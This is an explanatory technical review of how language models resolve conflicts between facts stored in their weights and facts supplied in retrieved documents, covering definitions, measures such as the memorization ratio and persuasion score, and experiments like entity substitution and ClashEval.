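# Conflicts between what a language model remembers and what it retrieves: how they are studied and why existing fixes are one-sided

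## Two sources of knowledge in one model

A large language model answers a question by generating text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the facts in its answer can come from two sources. The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that don't change between conversations. What the model can state from its weights alone is called its parametric knowledge, or memory. The second source is the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the question, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents that the surrounding software has added. The information in the prompt is called contextual knowledge, or context. A context-memory conflict occurs when context and memory support different answers. The model may follow either source, and either choice can be wrong.

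### How facts get into the weights, and when they stop

Developers train a language model by having it predict each next token in a very large body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them directly. For example, it comes to complete "The chief executive of Apple is" with "Tim Cook" because training on many sentences made that completion more probable.

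How well a model remembers a fact depends largely on how often the fact appears in its training text. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), eight small models, each with fewer than half a billion weights, got 77–84% of facts right if those facts occurred at least 1,024 times in the text, and 15–19% of the rarer ones. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) uses this dependence to keep a model from learning facts. It replaces the names of people, places and events in the training text with placeholders, so the model has no name to attach a fact to. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model through training and found that it kept learning some facts while losing others.

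A model that gives a wrong answer from memory may still have the right one stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model correctly answered four ordinary questions about it, two of which were reversed so that the answer became the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning before they answered.

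A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Its weights contain no information about later events. Developers could in principle keep training the model, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMLagBench* that this is often impractical for large models and that new material can damage what a model has already learned. Major updates are rare, so most models keep the same cutoff until the next release. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 30 April 2026.

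These dates are approximate. Anthropic defines its "reliable" cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable, so knowledge may be patchy on either side of it. Pęzik and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers abruptly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, had the expected drop in December 2024, but also an earlier one in February 2023. The earlier drop may be partly due to refusals, which rose from 29% to 47% at the same point. Models' answers about their own cutoffs are also unreliable. Grok-4's answer was a year earlier than the date its developer declared. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that knowledge can also extend a few months past the stated cutoff, and treats the release date as the safe upper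 bound.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

OpenAI advises developers to bridge the gap between a model's cutoff and current events with search tools. The general technique, which dates from 2020, is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A basic system works in four steps:

1. **Query.** A user asks a question, and the software turns it into a search, sometimes after rewording it.
2. **Retrieval.** A search component, the retriever, compares the query with a collection of documents, such as a company's files or the web, and picks the closest matches. Many retrievers cut documents into short passages beforehand and convert each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. "Closest" then means closest in those numbers.
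3. **Prompt.** The software pastes the chosen passages into the prompt beside the question.
4. **Answer.** The model generates an answer from the whole prompt, using the same weights as ever.

The retriever ranks passages by how well they match the query, and a false passage can match perfectly. None of the four steps changes the model's weights, so the old answer is still there when the new text arrives in the prompt. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) therefore consider conflicts inevitable in RAG.

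### One question, asked twice

For 15 years, the answer to the question "Who is Apple's CEO?" was Tim Cook. In April 2026, Apple (2026) announced that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would replace Cook on 1 September. Ternus took over that day, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026).

Claude Fable 5's training text ends before the April announcement that John Ternus would succeed Tim Cook as Apple's CEO. Its memory answer to "Who is the CEO of Apple?", meaning the answer it gives with no document in the prompt, should therefore be Tim Cook. Suppose a RAG system retrieves a headline about the announcement from the Philippine news site Inquirer.net: *John Ternus is new CEO of Apple, Tim Cook is executive chairman*. The headline ran months before the change took effect, so its answer is false in July 2026 but true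 in October.

| | Question asked in July 2026 | Question asked in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Context answer | John Ternus | John Ternus |
| Memory answer | Tim Cook | Tim Cook |
| True answer | Tim Cook | John Ternus |
| Source that is right | Memory | Context |

The question, the headline and the weights are the same in both columns, and the conflict between the two names gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires other information: today's date, the date of the page, a second page, or a record of how often pages from this source are right. In this example, the article beneath the headline helps by giving the effective date, 1 September. But a retriever that works with short passages may return only the headline, and many false pages contain nothing that corrects them.

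An answer in this example can meet two standards: factuality, which is agreement with the world, and context-faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied context, whether or not that context is true. In October, "John Ternus" meets both. In July, "John Ternus" is still faithful to the context, but only "Tim Cook" is factual. Which standard should take priority depends on the task. A summary of the article should name Ternus even in July, but a letter to Apple's chief executive that month should go to Cook.

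A model can be good at answering from a supplied document and poor at answering from memory, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models separately on whether their long answers stay within a supplied document and whether their short answers from memory are true. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the document test and 30.7% on the memory test, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. Scores on the two tests are not directly comparable, because the researchers deliberately kept memory questions that other models found hard, but that choice is less likely to explain why the two models swap ranks between the tests. Neither test measures conflict between the two sources, because the memory test supplies no document and the document test scores only whether the document supports the answer.

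### Where the two sources meet

Almost all current language models are transformers, and work on conflicts often refers to a few of their parts. The model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, then updates these lists through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Researchers call the running state at each position the residual stream. Each component reads the state, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the end of the prompt can copy "Ternus" from the headline many tokens earlier into the state that will produce the answer. Feed-forward layers process each position separately. Many researchers think these layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge. If so, when the state represents "Apple" and "CEO", they would add information that favours the answer "Cook".

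After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In an invented example, Cook and Ternus are single tokens and the only candidates. With no document, Cook has a logit of 5 and Ternus 4, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the headline raises the logit for Ternus by 3, Cook falls to 12% and Ternus rises to 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so the document can change the most probable answer without erasing anything from the model's memory.

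Language models probably don't separate context and memory neatly between attention heads and feed-forward layers, though that division is a useful first approximation. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes experiments in which her group removed most of the neurons in feed-forward layers with little effect on the model's predictions. She suggests this is because the weights of the attention heads also encode knowledge.

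### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues sort conflicts into three types, according to where the competing claims are found. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what is stored in the model's weights, as when the headline names Ternus but the model's answer from memory is Cook. In an inter-context conflict, parts of the prompt contradict each other. For the same question in July, a retriever might return both the premature headline and Apple's own statement that Cook would remain through the summer. In an intra-memory conflict, the competing claims are both in the weights because the training text was inconsistent, and the model's answer changes when the question is reworded.

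Intra-memory conflict matters for the Apple question because training text spans many years and still contains the names of former office holders. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) took 8,746 handovers of posts, including chief executive posts, from the public database Wikidata. They compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the old and new holders, excluding cases where a model could not recover the newer name. In 4–10% of the remaining cases, the old name was more probable when the question had no date and the new name was more probable when it had one, so the weights held both names. When the researchers copied the internal state at one layer from the run with the dated question into the run with the undated one, the answer flipped in 72–85% of these conflict cases.

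The effect can be far larger in models that people use. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, and Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 could usually name the new province for an old address when the question mentioned the reform. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date raised the figure to as much as 100% for some models but helped others much less. A question that contains an old address can be read as asking for the old province, and Phan and Nguyen think that two of the Claude models may have read it that way. Other models gave the old province even when the question used a ward's new name.

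The three kinds of conflict interact in a working RAG system. Phan and Nguyen also created an inter-context conflict by putting an old and a new passage into the same prompt. With both passages, seven small models that had not learned of the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time, compared with 2–19% when they received only the new passage. Five models that had learned of the reform gave outdated answers to no more than 5% of the questions with both passages. This fits the idea that memory helps determine which of two conflicting documents a model follows, but the five models also differ from the small ones in size or maker, so the comparison cannot isolate memory as the cause.

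From here on, this report focuses on context-memory conflict and discusses the other two kinds where they complicate it. Xu and colleagues trace this conflict to two causes. The first is time. When facts change after the training cutoff, the model's memory is out of date and the context is right, as in the October example. The second is misinformation in the context, in which case the memory is right. The premature headline is a mild case, and a page planted to deceive is a serious one. Xu and colleagues judged the remedies of 2024 ineffective because they did not distinguish between these two causes.

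## What counts as a conflict, and how a model's belief is measured

In the Apple example, the headline supported John Ternus, but the model's answer from memory was Tim Cook. Researchers who study conflict have to establish both what the context supports and what the model remembers for thousands of questions. An early definition, from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), is that a conflict occurs when information in the context contradicts what the model learned in training.

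A case counts as a context-memory conflict only if the model has its own answer, the context supports a different one, and the two can't both be right. Published datasets contain cases that fail at least one of these conditions.

In this literature, a model's "belief" usually means little more than an answer the model gives reliably when no document is present.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

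A model will usually give an answer whether or not it knows anything about the subject. If asked what an invented animal called a dogcat eats, it can reason from the name and pick something that dogs or cats eat. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) saw Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, do this with made-up species. A document that gives the dogcat another diet contradicts only a guess, so the first requirement for a conflict isn't met.

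The first requirement is also hard to apply when a model's answer varies with the phrasing of the question, as in the intra-memory conflicts that *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines. If a model names the old office holder when the question has no date and the new one when the question includes a date, a document that names the new holder contradicts the first answer but agrees with the second.

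When a fact has changed over time, whether two claims about it conflict depends on their dates. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives an example in which a document names Matt Garman as chief executive of Amazon Web Services from June 2024, while the model remembers Andy Jassy. Both men have held the job, so the claims are compatible once each is dated. They conflict only as answers to a question about the current chief executive.

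Some apparent disputes come from ambiguous questions. Liu and Roth cite "which COVID-19 vaccine was the first to be authorized by our government?", which has different right answers in different countries. Naming the country removes the conflict. Clarifying the question doesn't resolve a genuine dispute, because the two sides already interpret it the same way and still disagree. In such a dispute, a document can contradict the model even though no one can score either answer as true.

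A more specific answer can also be mistaken for a conflict. If the model's memory places a company in California and the document places it in Cupertino, the document has only added detail. Datasets sometimes treat compatible claims as conflicts. Cheng and colleagues illustrate conflict by changing "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" into a claim that he worked for 20 years as a basketball commentator, but one person can do both. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) ask for the most common occupation in a place called Kodimunai. In one of their passages, a significant number of residents work in fishing, and in the other, many work in fields such as IT and medicine. The passages suggest different answers, but both passages can be true, and neither identifies the most common occupation.

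An irrelevant document doesn't meet the second requirement because it supports no answer. For example, a page about the Earth's orbit doesn't contradict a model's belief about the Earth's shape.

Developers also use "memory" for the notes that AI agents often save and load into a later prompt. This report counts those notes as context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats a clash between an agent's memory and its stored procedures, or "skills", as an inter-context conflict.

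### Finding the memory answer

The simplest closed-book probe is a single question with no document. Cheng and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that included the option "unknown", and counted a fact as known if the model chose correctly. One of their sample questions asks what a cat preys on, with the options "fish", "tiger" and "unknown". A model that picks at random between the two animals would be counted as knowing the answer half the time.

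Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage in the prompt, rather than using a closed-book probe. They then replaced the answer in the passage with a different name and asked again. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) followed the same procedure. If the model still gives the original name, that name almost certainly came from the weights. If it gives the new name, the result doesn't show whether it ever knew the original, because it may have taken its first answer from the passage too. Keeping only correctly answered questions also excludes those on which memory is confidently wrong, where retrieval is most useful.

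In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately looked for wrong memories. They asked the model each question several times without a document, took the most frequent answer as its belief, and discarded the question if that answer came up less than half the time. They kept a remaining question only if two other language models both classified the belief as contradicting the evidence. This removes unstable guesses, but every repetition used the same wording, so a belief that depends on the wording could still pass.

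Sun and colleagues took questions for which a dataset lists at least two answers and asked the model, yes or no, whether each answer was correct. They asked about each answer separately and repeated this with several wordings of the prompt. They counted a belief only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative.

The rejection requirement guards against sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever a user says. A model that answers yes to everything would appear to believe both answers, so the rule credits it with neither. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their filter reduces the problem without eliminating it, and they treat the remaining beliefs as a conservative lower bound. The filter also excludes some genuine beliefs, because the datasets list more than one acceptable answer to each question and a model may correctly accept both.

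The filter removes many questions, and the number varies widely between models. From a pool of about 13,700 questions, the filter and a later quality check left 6,217 for the open model Qwen2.5-7B but only 177 for OLMo2-7B, which is also open and of similar size. The final set for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 7,250. Any comparison between models therefore also compares different sets of questions.

Even these yes/no beliefs did not always carry over to multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues told the models to answer from their own beliefs and gave them passages that agreed with those beliefs. GPT-5.2 chose the expected answer 89% of the time, and OLMo2-7B only 56%. Some of the failures may come from poor instruction-following, but a small model's yes/no belief is a weak guide to what it will say in other formats.

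*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests whether models believe facts that researchers have implanted in them, using three formats. The first is an open question, with ambiguous replies discarded. The second makes the model choose between the true and the false version. The third directly challenges the implanted belief by showing the model both versions and having it reason about which is more likely.

Researchers who can see a model's answer probabilities can also measure how strongly it favors an answer. In the invented example from the previous section, the model gave Cook a probability of 73% and Ternus 27%, a fairly weak preference that the top answer alone wouldn't show. But a probability may be low because the model lacks the information, because it has two competing answers, or because it splits the probability between two forms of the same answer, such as "Cook" and "Tim Cook".

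Semantic entropy deals with the last of these. Researchers sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and measure how widely the probability spreads over the groups. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it indicates competing answers in memory. In their detailed analysis of Llama-2, an older Meta model, semantic entropy had essentially no correlation with how far a document moved the answer (r = 0.003), which casts doubt on methods that rely on entropy to detect conflicts.

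### What the memorization ratio leaves out

A model with no answer in memory will tend to repeat what the document says, which looks in the results like willingness to give up a belief. Marjanović and colleagues count a case as "persuaded" if the model's closed-book answer differs from the document's and its answer with the document matches. Llama-2 was persuaded in 78% of cases involving facts that don't change, and its closed-book accuracy on those facts was 13%. Some of its wrong answers may have been firm beliefs, but many were probably guesses, and the 78% figure doesn't separate the two.

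The same problem affects the most common summary statistic in this field, the memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues introduced:

M = memory answers / (memory answers + context answers)

A ratio of 0 means that the model never kept its memory answer when it gave one of the two, and a ratio of 1 means that it always did. Here are invented results for two models, each with 100 conflict cases:

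| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory answer | 20 | 5 |
| Context answer | 60 | 15 |
| "I don't know" | 5 | 50 |
| Some other answer | 15 | 30 |
| Memorization ratio | 20/80 = 25% | 5/20 = 25% |

Model A usually follows the document, while Model B usually gives no answer or gives one that neither the document nor its memory supports. Both models have the same ratio because the formula leaves out missing and unsupported answers.

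Including questions the model can't answer from memory also distorts the ratio. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100, keeps its memory answer on 20 of those and switches to the document's answer on the other 20. Its true ratio is 50%. If the experimenter fails to remove the other 60 questions, and the model repeats the document on all of them, the ratio falls to 20/100, or 20%. A stricter belief test can therefore make the same model appear much more likely to keep its memory answer.

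The missing answers made up a substantial share of the results in the original experiments. Longpre and colleagues tested a model that can only copy a span of text from the passage, so its memorization ratio was close to zero. But on at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the substitution, it now gave neither the old name nor the new one. On a set of news questions unlike its training data, the figure was 27%.

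They also read 40 such answers from a model that writes its own text. About a fifth were variants of the old or new name that strict matching had missed, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". Nearly half were made up. For example, when the model was asked what "El Pollo Loco" means and given a passage altered to say "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", it answered "the oiled bird".

### Measuring degrees of influence

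The memorization ratio gives one number for a whole set of cases and counts only whether the answer switched. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted a measure for each document and each question, including those without a conflict. Their persuasion score compares the model's answer probabilities with and without a particular context:

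ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

Here q is a question about a particular person, place or thing, c is the context, and the sum runs over all possible answers a. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A score of zero means the context did not change the probability distribution over answers.

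Strictly, p(a | q) in this definition is an average over the contexts that might accompany the question, but closed-book probabilities can serve as a simple stand-in. The Apple headline changed the probability of Cook from 73% to 12% and that of Ternus from 27% to 88%, so its score is 0.12 · log(0.12/0.73) + 0.88 · log(0.88/0.27), or about 0.82 nats.

The susceptibility score belongs to the question. It is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by how probable each context is:

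χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

This score equals the mutual information between context and answer, or how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. A low score means that the model gives much the same answers whatever the context.

Du and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia, a family of open models with public training text. They wrote questions on 122 topics, such as a country's official language, and asked them about real and invented names. If memory reduces the influence of context, susceptibility should be lower for real names. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, it was lower by a statistically significant margin on 73 of the 122 topics with open questions and on 61 with yes/no questions. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, showed no significant difference, perhaps because it remembered too little about the real names. Susceptibility also tended to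 be lower when a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the correlation was modest (−0.23).

These scores avoid the hard cut-off between switching and not switching, but they have two weaknesses. Contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher persuasion scores than other contexts on 59% of the open topics, but on only 34% of the yes/no ones. The scores also can't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token, because Du and colleagues looked only at the next token to save computation.

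The persuasion score also doesn't distinguish a document that contradicts the model's memory from one that confirms it. A document that confirmed Cook and raised his probability from 73% to 95% would still score about 0.17 nats. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves the model's answers toward a chosen target.

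### Facts that change and facts in dispute

Most of these measures assume that a fact has one settled value. Marjanović and colleagues built DynamicQA to find out what happens when it doesn't. It has 5,689 questions in three groups, which they sorted by the edit histories of Wikidata and Wikipedia:

- **Static facts** had no recorded edits on Wikidata.
- **Temporal facts** had more than one edit, which Marjanović and colleagues took as a sign of change over time.
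- **Disputable facts** came from articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, where one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back. Both versions became possible answers.

Closed-book accuracy cannot be computed for the disputable group because neither version counts as correct. Human annotators had difficulty separating real disputes from vandalism and rewording, and their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

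Each question came with two contexts. For static and temporal facts, one was a Wikipedia passage and the other was the same passage with the answer replaced by a similar name. Llama-2 was persuaded in 78% of static cases, 61% of temporal cases and 64% of disputable ones. Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, which are about the same size, were also persuaded most often on static facts, though Qwen2-7B's rate was only two percentage points higher for static facts than for disputable ones.

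Retrieved text changes a model's answer less easily when the fact changes often than when it never changes, which is the reverse of what a user would want. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a fact is harder to update when the model's weights hold competing versions of it, and they conclude that retrieval will be less effective for the facts that most need updating.

The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive. The number of Wikidata edits was the best predictor of persuasion tested, but all the predictors together explained only about 14% of the variation. An edit may also correct a mistake or add a detail when nothing in the world has changed. Half the contexts for temporal facts contained a substituted name, so resistance to those contexts doesn't show resistance to a genuine update.

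### Influence without contradiction

Cheng and colleagues looked beyond conflict altogether. Their benchmark, EchoQA, covers four relations between a document and what the model knows. Take a model that remembers Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive, and an invented person called Maria:

| Relation | Document | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Tim Cook runs Apple | Who runs Apple? |
| Complementary | Maria works for Apple | Who runs the company Maria works for? |
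| Conflicting | John Ternus runs Apple | Who runs Apple? |
| Irrelevant | Apple has its headquarters in Cupertino | Who runs Apple? |

They first tested which facts each of six models knew, then built documents around those facts. The questions came from four existing datasets covering science, general facts and common sense. Every question offered "unknown" as an option, and even the most neutral instruction was to combine the document with the model's own knowledge. When the document conflicted with the model's memory, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, kept its remembered answer in more than 10% of cases, but few other models did.

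The more surprising results came from documents that did not contradict the model's knowledge. Complementary questions require combining information from a document with knowledge the model has already demonstrated. On ALCUNA, a dataset of invented species, GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 36% of these questions without a document and 60% with one. For Llama 3.1-70B, the figure rose from 24% to 63%. Cheng and colleagues read 200 answers to questions that Llama 3.1-70B had answered correctly without a document but failed with one. In 93.5% of them, the model had relied on the document and the answer options, even calling the information insufficient.

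Part of this increase is probably desirable. Without a document, a model can only answer a question about an invented species by guessing from its name, as with the dogcat, and a model that stops guessing hasn't lost any knowledge. A better comparison is with a prompt that contains both halves of the information. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to such prompts only 8% of the time, so it could do the reasoning, and its failures were mostly in supplying the missing fact from memory.

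Tests with irrelevant documents give cleaner evidence, because the model has already answered the same question correctly without documents. On one set of general facts, GPT-4o answered "unknown" 50% of the time when the prompt contained irrelevant documents. Instructing it to state its own knowledge first reduced this to 0.5%. The knowledge was evidently still available, but the documents had made the model less likely to use it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because developers teach models to answer either from a supplied text or from memory, and rarely from both together.

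They describe the suppression of memory as universal, but o1 doesn't fit this well. Its "unknown" answers on the invented species fell from 66% to 46% when it received a complementary document, and it answered "unknown" only 6% of the time when given irrelevant documents. All six models date from 2024, so the effect may be weaker in current reasoning models.

A conflict should be defined as a contradiction between the answer a model remembers and the one it retrieves. The model has to choose between its sources only when the two answers cannot both be right, and only then can an experimenter score the choice. A wider definition would include cases where the model should use both sources, which is a different skill.

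Testing remedies only on contradictions is too narrow. Augenstein notes that outright conflicts are rare in retrieved text, so most of the documents a working system retrieves will support, add to or be unrelated to what the model knows. Training a model to defer to documents could lower its memorization ratio on every conflict benchmark while making it more likely to answer "unknown" when the document doesn't contain the answer and the model's own memory is right.

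## Experiments that alter the document

Most research on context-memory conflict uses one basic experiment, which has four steps:

1. Find the memory answer, either with a closed-book probe or with one of the substitutes for it described above.
2. Build a passage that contradicts the memory answer.
3. Ask the same question again with the passage in the prompt.
4. Count the memory answers, the context answers and the replies that match neither.

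The question and the weights stay the same, so apart from random variation, a change in the answer must come from the passage. Yet two early studies that followed these steps reached opposite conclusions. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues reported that models often kept their old answers when a passage contradicted them. In 2023, Xie, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that models nearly always switched. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies carried out the second step.

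### Replacing a name

The name swap that Longpre and colleagues used is called entity substitution. Their software took questions whose answer was a person, place, organization, date or number, and replaced that answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the dataset. In one altered passage, the United States enters the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan. The researchers mainly tested T5, a Google model they had first trained to answer questions from a single retrieved passage.

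A model that relied on the passage would always give the new name. After training on Natural Questions, a standard set of general-knowledge questions, T5 rarely gave the new name in more than half of cases, and it gave the old name in up to 20%. After training on questions about news articles, it gave the old name in up to 75%. For one test set, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* quotes 17% old names, 47% new names and, by subtraction, 36% other answers. Old names were therefore 27% of the answers that gave either name, a figure called the memorization ratio. The 47% is the share of answers that followed the passage, though secondary accounts sometimes report it as the share that came from memory.

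The memory that competed with the passage came largely from T5's training on similar questions. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on the training questions themselves, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The ratio on familiar questions also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion.

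Some of the altered passages were of poor quality. Human graders judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and found the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. T5 was most likely to keep its old answer when the replacement was absurd. When Longpre and colleagues put a name where a date or number belonged, T5 kept its old answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

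### A hundred passages instead of one

Retrieval systems usually return several passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* repeated the substitution with up to 100 passages, using Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system built on T5. When the new name replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it, the memorization ratio fell to 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a set of trivia questions.

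The models' reliance on memory depended on how often their training passages contained the right answer, not on the number of passages in the prompt. A version trained with 100 passages but tested with one had a ratio of 1.5%, compared with 14.1% for a version trained and tested with one. The 100 training passages contained the right answer for 89% of questions and the single passage for only 49%, so the first version could nearly always copy its answer from the text during training. Longpre and colleagues had likewise found that T5 relied more on memory after training on worse retrieval results, which contained the answer less often. In effect, these systems learned from their training data how much to rely on passages, and this carried over to the test.

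The researchers also changed the name in a random half of the passages that mentioned it. On Natural Questions, the system then gave the old name in 52% of cases and the new one in 25%. On the trivia questions, the figures were 59% and 15%. The researchers concluded that the system relies on its memory when the evidence is evenly split.

That conclusion is plausible, but the paper's own results for answers that had not appeared in question-answering training weaken it. When every passage carried the new name, memory had almost no effect on these answers (a ratio of 0.45%). When only half the passages were altered, the ratio was 62%, not far below the 71% for answers that had appeared in training. Part of the old name's advantage may arise because the altered passages fit the question less well than the untouched ones.

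Another test in the same study examined what a low memorization ratio means. The researchers negated the sentences around the name instead of changing the name itself, so that a passage about the Buffalo Bills' 1995 title now denied that they had won. Even when every such sentence in all 100 passages was negated, the system gave the denied answer 71% of the time. It seems to have looked for a name or date of the right type and mostly ignored what the passage claimed about it.

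### Passages written to persuade

Xie and colleagues objected that replacing a name in a passage leaves the rest of the text as evidence for the original answer. In their example, the altered text reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and ChatGPT still answers Washington D.C. Only the word "London" supports the new answer, while the country and the monument both point to Washington. A model that gives the original answer here may be responding sensibly to a corrupted text.

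They therefore had ChatGPT write coherent counter-evidence from scratch. First, each of eight models answered a question from memory and wrote a short passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage for a rival answer. One such passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, citing the French government's website and a royal palace in the city. A separate model checked that each passage supported its intended answer. The researchers also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after seeing its own supporting passage, since that suggested the original belief was weak. For ChatGPT, which was also one of the eight models, this left 7,947 of the 14,267 questions in PopQA, a dataset about people, places and creative works. Each model then chose between its memory answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

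When the prompt contained two passages, both supporting the rival answer, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7%. It chose "uncertain" in 0.2% of cases, so it followed the passages about 96% of the time. GPT-4's ratio was 8.9%, and those of the five open models ranged from 1.7% to 4.6%. The ratios varied much more on a second dataset, of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, ranging from 2.6% to 44.9%.

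Newer models explain only part of the gap between 2021 and 2023. When Xie and colleagues gave their eight models passages with substituted names, the models kept the answers they remembered far more often than with the study's other passages, especially the three commercial models.

Besides being more coherent, a passage generated for an experiment can repeat its claim, give reasons for it and closely resemble the question. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) paired a retrieved passage with a machine-written one when only one of them had the right answer. GPT-4 answered 91% of questions correctly when the machine-written passage was right, and 18% when the retrieved one was. The study attributes this partly to the closer match between generated text and the question, and partly to retrieval software that cuts documents into incomplete pieces. Counter-evidence written by ChatGPT may therefore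 override a model's remembered answer more often than an equally false web page would.

Xie and colleagues next mixed passages for and against the memory answer. These are the memorization ratios on PopQA:

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for memory, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
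| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

Adding a single passage that supported the model's memory brought back many of the memory answers that counter-evidence alone had displaced. GPT-4 gave its memory answer half the time even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. With two passages supporting each answer, all eight models favoured memory, at ratios from 54% to 76%. With one passage for each, ChatGPT and one of the open models fell below 50%, so the bias is not universal.

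The order of the passages could matter as much as their content. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33% when the passage supporting its memory answer came first and 83% when the opposing passage came first. GPT-4's ratio stayed between 61% and 63%. In the Apple example, one outdated page about Tim Cook among the October search results could make a model give the old answer when it would otherwise have accepted the new one.

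### Small errors, large errors and confidence

Entity substitution, as Longpre and colleagues used it, does not test cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong. A model that ignored every document would therefore look ideal if judged only on whether its answers were true. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested both this case and the reverse.

They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a page that contained the answer. They then altered each page in up to ten ways, from slight errors to absurd ones. Most numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and years moved by as much as a century. For names, a slight change turned Bob Green into Rob Greene, and a comical one turned him into Blob Lawnface. The results for six models of the time were:

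| Model | Followed a wrong document when memory was right | Followed a right document when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

According to the paper's abstract, models gave up correct answers for false ones over 60% of the time, but that holds only for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. GPT-4o and Claude Opus both accepted 90% of the correct documents, but Opus accepted about half as many of the wrong ones. A model can therefore be harder to mislead than another without being harder to correct, at least on short factual questions like these.

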